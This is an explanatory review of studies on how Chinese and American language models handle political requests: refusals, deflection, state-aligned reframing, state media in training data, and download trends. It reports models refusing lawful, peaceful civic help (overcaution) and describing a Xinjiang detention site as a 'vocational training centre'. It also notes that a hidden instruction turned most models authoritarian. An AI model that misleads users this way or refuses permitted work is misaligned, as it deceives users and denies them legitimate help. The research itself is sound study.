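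Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused more political requests than American models, by 18.4 percentage points. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models in every possible way, 24 percent of the assignments gave a difference at least that large, so chance could easily explain it. The difference also disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. These results therefore don't establish that Chinese models generally refuse more political requests. They don't contradict Pan and Xu's findings either, because Pan and Xu asked for facts about China, while Liu and colleagues tested requests such as help with rigging an election, which any cautious developer might want its model to refuse.

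### Criticising and organising

Liu and colleagues learned more by comparing each model's answers to different versions of the same request. They wrote 216 political requests in the voice of ordinary citizens, all lawful and peaceful, about 18 policies such as the minimum wage, pensions and voter identification. The versions were set in Chinese cities, foreign democracies or invented towns such as Kingsport, and the user either supported or opposed the government's policy. The user wanted help either with organising other people, for instance in a protest, petition, boycott or strike, or with research or writing they would do alone. When only the place changed, the rest of the request stayed the same word for word, apart from the name for the government.

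The Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in foreign countries and 28.5 percent of those set in invented towns. After adjustment for the other factors, moving a request from a foreign country to China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with one in China and pointed the user to official channels. The models refused requests set in invented towns about as often as those set in real foreign cities, so they were reacting to China rather than to place names in general.

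The type of activity mattered too, as the Chinese models' refusal rates show:

| | Research or writing alone | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

On average, the refusal rate was 27.1 points higher when a request involved organising and 15.0 points higher when it involved opposing the government. The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help someone acting alone criticise it. This suggests that the refusals do not serve only to protect the government from criticism.

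Political scientists argue that a government might want this because protest threatens it more than criticism does. Criticism alone does limited damage, and rulers can even use it to learn where officials are failing. Each person's willingness to join a protest depends on how many others they expect to come. That number is hard to guess in a repressive country because many people publicly state views they don't privately hold, usually out of fear, which economists call preference falsification. A crowd in the street, or a petition with thousands of names, shows people that they are not alone. Earlier research on Chinese social media, which Liu and colleagues build on, found that censors left much harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that could bring people together.

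A rally in favour of the government carries some of the same risk. Its organisers learn who will turn up and how to reach them, and they can use those contacts later for another purpose. The crowd can also change its slogans. For a government that fears coordination, the safest rule is to require permission for political organising, whatever the cause.

When community activities had no political content, a request to organise others raised the Chinese models' refusals by only 8 points, so organising alone does not explain their refusals. American models showed both effects, but more weakly.

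The averages in the table, which combine all three settings, also limit this interpretation. The models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, so organising can have raised the refusal rate there by at most about 28 points. For the overall increase to reach 27 points, organising must have raised refusals about as much in foreign and invented towns. A boycott in Kingsport poses little threat to China's government. The models therefore seem to combine a general caution about China with a general caution about political organising, rather than respond specifically to what would threaten the Chinese state. The state's fear of coordination may be the source of the caution about organising, but the models apply that caution much more widely.

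The theory predicts that Chinese models will tolerate complaint and stop only mobilisation, but they refused 41.7 percent of requests from people who wanted to oppose a policy on their own. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models could tell the two apart by asking them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four Chinese models agreed to classify everything, and they correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. These models can therefore recognise the difference but don't act on it. One plausible reason is that a developer risks punishment if its model answers a request it should have refused, while an unnecessary refusal usually only annoys a customer.

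Two AI reviewers coded the responses, and their verdicts closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. The study's main limitations are that it included models from only four Chinese companies and can't show whether regulation, training text or the developers' own caution produced the pattern. Users may still be able to get information from a model that often refuses, since the models that refused most readily were not the ones whose refusals were hardest to bypass.

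### From refusing to reframing

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was 29.2 points, almost the same as in English. But the models often avoided the request without openly refusing it, either by sending users to official channels or by hedging so heavily that the answer was of little use. These deflections made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded them as successes.

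A model can also answer fully and give the government's version of events. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for this in models that read images as well as text. They collected 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Tibet and the 1989 protests, and used them to question nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. In most tasks the model had to describe an image, but in one it was given only the subject's name and had to introduce the subject. They ran the tasks in both Chinese and English and collected 21,708 responses.

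Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every response. They recorded refusals separately from what Yang and colleagues call state-aligned framing, meaning a description that advances the official account over the documented facts. Most of the study's figures rest on Claude's judgements, which put such framing at 10.9 percent of responses and refusals at 4.1 percent. The most common method was to replace a sensitive subject with a harmless one. Responses described tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre.

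Four of the models were successive versions from Alibaba's Qwen series, which allowed a comparison over time:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

The newest model gave the official account in a third of its responses, nearly seven times as often as the oldest. The later versions refused less often than the first, so counting only refusals would make them look more open.

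Users are less likely to notice a misleading description than a refusal. A refusal shows them that the system won't discuss something, so they can search elsewhere or ask another model. A confident description of a "training centre" gives no such warning. Users would recognise the problem only if they already knew what the photograph shows, and then they would have had little reason to ask. The longer answers of newer models may make this worse, because detail makes an answer look thorough.

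Software that detects refusals also tends to miss reframed answers. Yang and colleagues ran the responses through a keyword detector, which searches for typical phrases of apology and inability. It found 73 percent of the explicit refusals but under 5 percent of the reframed answers.

The reason the Qwen models changed is less certain. Four versions are too few to establish a firm trend, and they differ in size and, in the last case, in basic design. Yang and colleagues think changes in post-training are a likely cause. The newer models may also recognise more of the images. A model that identifies only "some people in a square" can't repeat the official account of the 1989 protests. Recognition clearly matters elsewhere in the study, because framing rose from 9.8 percent when the models were shown an image of a subject to 36.5 percent when they were given its name instead. Even a bare silhouette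 of a famous 1989 image sometimes prompted the official account, while silhouettes of a cat or a child never did. Better recognition could therefore account for part of the increase, but it would not explain why a model that recognises an event gives the government's version of it.

Judging whether an answer is slanted is also difficult. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 responses and agreed much less about framing than about refusals. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that a majority of the experts considered slanted, but seldom flagged an answer that the majority had not, so the true rates of slant are probably higher. The two judges' results also differ on the gap between countries. The Chinese models slanted their answers 3.2 times as often as the two Western ones by Claude's judgements, but only 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's. All nine models were small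 enough to run on a good home computer, and the large commercial systems might behave differently.

### Answers about other countries

Large Chinese models insert Chinese government positions even when the question has nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 with the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, political opposition and foreign policy. Claude then scored how far each answer strayed from the country in question towards China.

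When Kimi was asked how Australia views the international order, it began with a sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On sensitive subjects, Kimi made a similar shift to China in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Most of these answers barely discussed the country in the question. It made no difference whether that country was friendly or hostile to China. Questions about food, geography and history did not cause the shift unless they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

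This result and Liu and colleagues' finding that the country in the request made an enormous difference can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked for help with political action, which a model can decline to give, and counted refusals. CEIAS asked for information and counted official phrases. A model could help with a petition in Toronto and still repeat Beijing's principles when asked about Canada's treatment of minorities.

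These spillovers suggest that the method is crude. Chinese officials gain little when a model answers a question about Estonia without mentioning Estonia, and the developer loses a useful answer. The spillovers probably occur because the models learned to associate words such as "human rights" and "opposition" with approved phrases, but not to check which country the question was about. DeepSeek once declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

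CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used an AI model to score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore describe what an OpenRouter customer would receive. The same models could behave differently in their makers' apps or on a private computer.

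### The language of the question

Researchers disagree about how much the language of a question matters, largely because they measure different things. Pan and Xu counted refusals and found that language mattered much less than where the model came from. The image study by Yang and colleagues found that questions in Chinese drew slightly fewer refusals than those in English (3.4 against 4.9 percent) but far more state-aligned framing (16.0 against 5.9 percent). Every model they tested, including the Western ones, showed more of this framing in Chinese.

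CEIAS found a similar increase. On the ten subjects with the most problems, the four models inserted substantial amounts of official Chinese material into 24 percent of their English answers and 59 percent of their Mandarin ones. GLM-5 had the largest increase, from 8 percent in English to 62 percent in Mandarin. For Qwen 3.5, the rate was about 14 percent in both languages.

On this evidence, the language of the question affects what a model offers instead of a straight answer more than how often it refuses. One result from Liu and colleagues fits this pattern less well. In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 points smaller than in English, and it remained smaller when they counted deflections as failures to help. Still, testing only in English is likely to give too favourable an impression of the answers Chinese speakers receive, including the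 many who live outside China.

### Loyalty to a government and a taste for authority

None of this establishes that Chinese models favour authoritarian government in general. Two studies address this more directly, and they seem to disagree.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from several regions. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. In a fresh conversation, they showed each description to the same model and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person, on a five-point scale. They avoided asking for opinions directly because models' answers to such questions change with small differences in wording.

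The results differed by language and by the region where the developer was based. They differed most between Chinese models writing in Chinese and American models writing in English. The American group was much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group was more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language and origin, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences by region when they averaged over languages.

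Models from the same country also differed. When prompted in Chinese, Baidu's model leaned more towards China and Russia than Alibaba's Qwen did, perhaps because Baidu serves the domestic market while Alibaba wants customers abroad. Among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok differed most. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they train their models.

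On the *AuAu* benchmark, models from authoritarian countries gave no more authoritarian answers than other models. The benchmark is based on right-wing authoritarianism, a concept from psychology that, despite its name, does not refer to a political party. It combines submission to established authority, aggression towards people whom authority condemns, and attachment to traditional norms. Models respond to statements from 15 questionnaires, for example that a country needs law and order more than civil rights, first by choosing a level of agreement and later in their own words. They also choose a course of action in 120 invented situations and complete 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues.

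When the models responded to the statements in their own words, the rate of authoritarian answers ranged from 15 percent for YandexGPT to 79 percent for GigaChat, both Russian. The American Grok and the European EuroLLM were both at about 52 percent, and the Chinese DeepSeek was at 17 percent. In the realistic tasks, the rate was below 8 percent for every model. A model's ratings of the statements on a fixed scale did not predict how it behaved in those tasks, but its free responses did to some extent.

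Only two of the 17 models were Chinese, and four were the same American model at different stages of training. The benchmark can show that an authoritarian home country doesn't guarantee an authoritarian model, but it included too few models from each country to detect a modest difference between countries. Authoritarian attitudes are also easy to add later. A hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views made 15 of the 17 models do so, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT.

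The paper that introduces *AuAu* describes Buyl and colleagues as finding that models from authoritarian countries hold more authoritarian opinions. Buyl and colleagues' measurements don't establish this, because they measured how favourably a model described particular people. A model, like a person, can favour one side's people without favouring authority in general, or the reverse. Someone can prefer Chinese officials to Hong Kong's opposition out of loyalty to one side, without believing that citizens everywhere should obey. Someone else might want order and obedience at home and still despise the government in Beijing.

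*AuAu* and the CEIAS experiment both tested DeepSeek V3.2 in English. In *AuAu*, its score for general authoritarianism was among the lowest. But when CEIAS asked it about the ten most sensitive subjects, it inserted substantial amounts of official Chinese material in 35 percent of its answers. The refusals that Liu and colleagues recorded also fit this pattern. A model that favoured authority in general should be willing to help organise a rally for the government, but the Chinese models often declined.

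Other differences between the two studies may have contributed. Buyl and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, and *AuAu* used only English, in which models tend to repeat the official Chinese line less.

The Russian models show a similar separation between domestic politics and general attitudes. *AuAu* places GigaChat and YandexGPT at opposite ends of its scale. But *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that earlier versions of both refused questions about political figures most often when asked in Russian and when the person was born in Russia, sometimes with what looked like a prewritten reply. In some refusals, the model only said that it did not know the person. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since a Russian model should know Russian politicians best.

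## Do state restrictions affect models built in freer countries?

State restrictions affect American models, but much less than Chinese ones. American models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and several refuse more often to criticise repressive governments than freer ones. Training data probably explains much of the favourable language. The refusals are harder to explain because outsiders can see only what the models write.

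### State news in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six linked studies to test how a government can influence a model it does not regulate. The studies examine influence through the public text from which all developers draw their training data. State outlets have an advantage here because they are often free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly put their articles behind paywalls or sue AI companies for using them.

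Five of the six studies concern China. The Communist Party's Publicity Department writes articles that both party and commercial newspapers must print. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 such articles from earlier research and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political philosophy. They call this material state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet carries it.

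The researchers then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64 percent) shared long sequences of words with the state-coordinated articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the subject, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model trained on this collection therefore learns about Xi Jinping partly from the government's own wording.

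Most of the matching documents contained passages of official wording among other material, rather than being reprints. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still collect nearly nine-tenths of them. However, the method cannot distinguish pages that repeat an official phrase from pages that quote it to criticise it.

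OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training data for ChatGPT and Claude, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. Five of the companies' commercial models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This material was therefore very probably in their training data, but the models will not necessarily repeat these phrases when someone asks about Xi Jinping.

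Both of these studies are descriptive. They establish that the text is present, and leave open whether it changes any answers.

### Adding state news to a small model

To test the effect directly, Waight and colleagues took copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and gave them additional pretraining on up to 64,000 documents. One copy received news scripted by the government. Another received news from state-controlled papers that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third received ordinary Chinese web pages, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media. All the copies then had the same post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

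The researchers put 144 questions about China to each copy in Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the extra text made no difference, each would win about half the time. The copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

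Some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy. The copy trained on unscripted news also answered no but described China's system as mixed, and the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable on average, and scripted news had the largest effect. Language and subject matter cannot easily explain the difference between scripted and unscripted news, because both came from the Chinese press and covered similar subjects. Censorship has also removed criticism from the ordinary web pages, so comparing them with scripted news probably understates the total effect of media control.

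This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers varied the training text and measured the result, so it provides the only direct evidence of cause. The experiment still differs from how companies train large models. The small model was trained on the state news last, and the most recent training text tends to influence a model most. The researchers give the same reason for caution in their article for Good Authority, a political science website. A commercial model is trained on such articles among trillions of other words. The effect was also weaker when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, which suggests that developers can undo some of it with Chinese post-training. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

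The training also affected answers in other languages. The shift was strongest in Chinese, clear in Japanese and weaker in Korean, in line with how many characters each language shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed less.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from the same material, they should also describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time when the question was about China and 52.8 percent of the time when it was about another country, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

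The researchers used AI models as judges to extend the comparison to three more models. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. In this sample, the more capable model from each company showed the larger gap. The models did not consistently favour Britain or the United States when answering in Chinese, so general politeness towards governments does not explain the gap.

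Several of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese than in English. China's media may therefore lead an American chatbot to give a more favourable answer about Kim Jong Un when asked in Chinese.

The researchers controlled the language of the question, so the experiment tested the effect of language, not of state media alone. Chinese and English text differ in many ways. For example, Chinese writers may write more warmly about China out of patriotism. The experiment with Llama makes it likely that state media is part of the explanation but cannot establish how large a part.

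The same gap appeared when Waight and colleagues used questions that real people had written, including 822 that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In their sample of ChatGPT requests that raised Chinese politics in Chinese, half were for text such as school essays and work documents, and 30 percent were for information or opinions. A slanted answer can therefore end up in an essay that other people read, with no sign of where the slant came from.

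The difference between American and Chinese models is larger than this gap. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their prompts, in both languages, which is consistent with Pan and Xu's findings on refusals. A model can also favour the Chinese government without being hostile to its rivals. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high with 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news and found it largely free of anti-American sentiment.

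### The audit of 37 countries

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Denmark. The national media there probably supply much of a model's training text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

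For countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the point of comparison. It did not appear when the questions were about China or the United States, so the languages themselves don't seem to make models more favourable to governments in general.

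This study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online, and any of these could affect the answers. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies alone has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. Their argument is reasonable, although only the experiment on small models tests the causal step.

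The 37 countries do not include China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a great deal of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and uses a language that is spoken mostly in one country and is scarce in training data. By that reasoning, even if North Korean media use uniform wording, they should have little effect on answers in Korean, because most Korean speakers live in South Korea and publish far more online. The likely effect of Iranian media is less clear, because the Iranian state publishes a great deal, but Persian is also widely spoken in Afghanistan and by emigrants who can write freely.

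The models in the original studies date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. Every new model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourable answers had a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The new models also completed many more of the state's phrases, though part of that increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the site's page on this test, the new models were instructed to continue the text directly, which would make them more likely to comply. The researchers did not repeat the pretraining experiment on a large commercial model, which only the companies could do.

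In Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) presented this research as a sign that American models may not be immune to Beijing's censorship. That describes the effect fairly, but Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. They worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose. Readers can discount an article in the *People's Daily* because they know who publishes it, but they get no such warning when a chatbot rewords the same account. A company could make answers consistent across languages by translating every question into English first, but the state's text would remain in the training data.

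### Two scripts for one language

Questions in Chinese and English are never exact equivalents, and the two languages serve different cultures. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing the two Chinese scripts. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different characters and may draw on different parts of its training data.

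The researchers asked each of seven American models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained, and 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. Asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, ChatGPT described mass detention and genocide when answering in traditional Chinese characters. Its answer in simplified characters covered language, farming and festivals, and mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han majority.

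To measure this on a larger scale, Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. The program then correctly sorted 91 percent of a separate set of news articles into Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, answers in simplified characters resembled the censored text more often than answers in traditional characters did. Llama showed a difference on ordinary nouns as well, so its result may have little to do with politics. The two Claude models showed the reverse pattern, and almost none of their answers in simplified characters resembled censored text.

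Ahmed and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that every model they tested showed evidence of censorship bias. They used several tests and treated a difference in refusals between traditional and simplified Chinese characters as possible evidence, whichever script had more. The models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, the opposite of the pattern expected from censorship in mainland text. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of that difference. The study gives good reason to think that script changes some models' answers on sensitive subjects, but the effect is uneven.

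Chinese speakers who live outside China may be the people most exposed to Chinese state narratives in foreign chatbots. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the diaspora tends to read Chinese-language news from outside the mainland, and so probably uses foreign chatbots too. Some of these people left China to escape political control, and could encounter the government's version of events again in an American product. So could a student in Singapore, where simplified characters are standard, without any connection to mainland China. This harm is a hypothesis, since Ahmed and colleagues did not study what diaspora users ask or whether the answers change their minds. Huang and colleagues found a similar gradient in DeepSeek-R1, whose slant was strongest in simplified characters, weaker in traditional ones and almost absent in English.

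Asking in English and requesting an answer in Chinese reduced the bias in most models but did not remove it. This workaround helps only people who can write English and who suspect that asking in Chinese would bias the answer.

### Requests to criticise ten governments

Training data can make a model's answers more favourable to a government. In the study that included the protest flyers, the Oversight Board tested whether models would help people criticise a government. Eight of the ten models came from American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and two from DeepSeek. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no part in the research.

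The Board chose five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer or a satirical limerick), three asked for an opinion, and two asked for material that justified or made light of violence. All the prompts were in English. The Board repeated each one five times and collected 13,524 responses.

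The models refused 14 percent of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. A flyer or poem that contained no criticism counted as a refusal, so a model could not lower its refusal rate by writing something bland. The two DeepSeek models do not explain the gap, since the averages without them would be roughly 16 and 34 percent.

The models differed greatly, as the figures for eight of them show:

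| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Grok and Gemini 3 Flash, both commercial models, wrote everything the Board asked for. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but barely distinguished between the two groups. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than half of the requests about restrictive countries, more than either DeepSeek model. Most models were also less likely to write flyers than poems. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models they tested, which were less likely to help people organise than to help them write alone.

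When asked for opinions, the models declined to answer 41 percent of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. When they answered, they were more likely to tell users to support the governments of the permissive places, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57 percent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of the 145 such answers about permissive places.

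A few talkative models produced most of these differences. Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models gave most of the advice against protest, and both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese. Llama never recommended supporting restrictive governments, usually citing human rights, yet it sometimes answered that there was no good reason to protest against them.

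### Why the models refused

The models' own explanations do not settle why they refused, because an explanation is also generated text and need not describe what caused the refusal. The models cited a rule against criticising named leaders, for example, but applied it selectively. Their other reasons varied. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws in nearly all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, while DeepSeek-V3 declined to criticise the Saudi government, citing Saudi law, the safety of people linked to the flyer, and interference in sovereign states.

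The Board describes its findings as restrictive laws spreading beyond the countries that passed them, but two of its results fit this poorly. Turkey actively enforces laws against insulting the authorities, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested about President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive places. Some models may be reacting to how contentious a subject is rather than whether criticism is illegal.

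Concern for users' safety is a plausible alternative explanation. A protester caught with a flyer about the Thai king could go to prison, and a cautious developer might not want its product to have written it. The Board ran its queries from Australia to test how models treat people outside the reach of these laws, but the prompts did not give the user's location. The flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model had good reason to assume that the flyer would be used there. The Board therefore did not test its own example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticise China or Saudi Arabia. But safety cannot explain every result, because people in Taiwan can criticise their president without danger.

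Training data could cause refusals through a different mechanism from the one that produces favourable answers. The Board's prompts were in English, and the models' English training data includes plenty of criticism of these governments. Llama's references to human rights also suggest that it had not adopted the governments' official accounts. It may instead have learned from accurate news reports that people go to prison for insulting the Thai king, and so have come to associate the subject with danger. In that case, a repressive law would influence the model through the reporting of a free press, and removing state propaganda from the training data would not prevent the refusals.

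Post-training probably matters as well. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and may share much of their training text, but one refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. The Board suspects weak, uneven patterns come from the training data and consistent ones from post-training. When models were asked for their opinions, the results fit the companies' stated aims fairly well. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and Claude models often declined to give a view. xAI says it aims to maximise users' control, and Grok almost always answered.

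The most serious possibility is that companies deliberately decided to satisfy foreign governments, but it also has the least evidence. Most of the companies tell users not to break local laws, but this condition of use does not show that a government asked for anything. If companies disclosed the government requests they receive, as the Board wants, outsiders could at least check whether refusals follow those requests.

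The experiment's main result also rests on only two prompts and ten places that the Board selected by hand. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, but the data are compatible with anything from about 3 to 27 times. The direction of the difference is therefore much more certain than its size. A larger study could separate safety from censorship by telling the model where the user is and where the flyer will be used. If a model refused to write a flyer about the Thai king for a rally in Brisbane but wrote one about King Charles, danger to local protesters would be a weak explanation for the refusal.

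## Would users in other countries accept such models?

Developers around the world already download Chinese open-weight models in enormous numbers, mainly because the models are good and cheap. But in most surveyed countries, people trust China on AI less than they trust the United States or the European Union, and many people who use the models may never ask them about politics. Widespread use is therefore weak evidence that people would trust a Chinese model's account of a protest, and even weaker evidence that they endorse the values built into it.

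### Use outside China

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads in total and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models took the lead that summer, and a year later their total had grown nearly twelvefold. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for more than four-fifths of that total.

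Growth has continued since then. According to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*, Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's figure of 3 billion includes other platforms. Hugging Face's count is not directly comparable with Lambert and Brand's, which leaves out image generators and some other kinds of model.

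Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand point out that automated tests may download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the count. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Among large models, the American GPT-OSS 120B was far more popular for its size than DeepSeek V3.2. The totals also don't separate downloads by country, but most probably came from outside China, which blocked Hugging Face in 2023.

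OpenRouter, the service that CEIAS used to reach Chinese models, measures use more directly by counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Chinese models processed about half of OpenRouter's tokens in one week in August. That share comes from comparing the Chinese models' count in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, with the total of 69 trillion in Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. But OpenRouter's count leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through its maker's own app.

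Chinese models are also popular in South Korea, a democracy and an American ally. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, cites a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that developers there published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Almost half were adapted from Chinese models, up from 1.2 percent in 2023.

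| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| OpenRouter use, 3 to 9 August 2026 (Global Times) | 34.25 trillion tokens | 9.17 trillion tokens |
| Basis of new South Korean models, January to August 2026 (Ma) | 49.3% | 35.9% |

Price explains much of this. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, notes that most Chinese developers publish their models and charge far less than competitors for their best products. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, published by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites an estimate by UBS that about 60 percent of companies have limited their AI spending in some way. Many now use the most expensive models only for difficult work and give simple tasks to cheap ones, some of them Chinese. Companies also like to run a model themselves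 so that they don't depend on one supplier. These reasons are commercial, and companies that use a model like Qwen only for routine tasks, such as sorting invoices, may never see what it writes about political subjects such as Tibet.

### Trust in China

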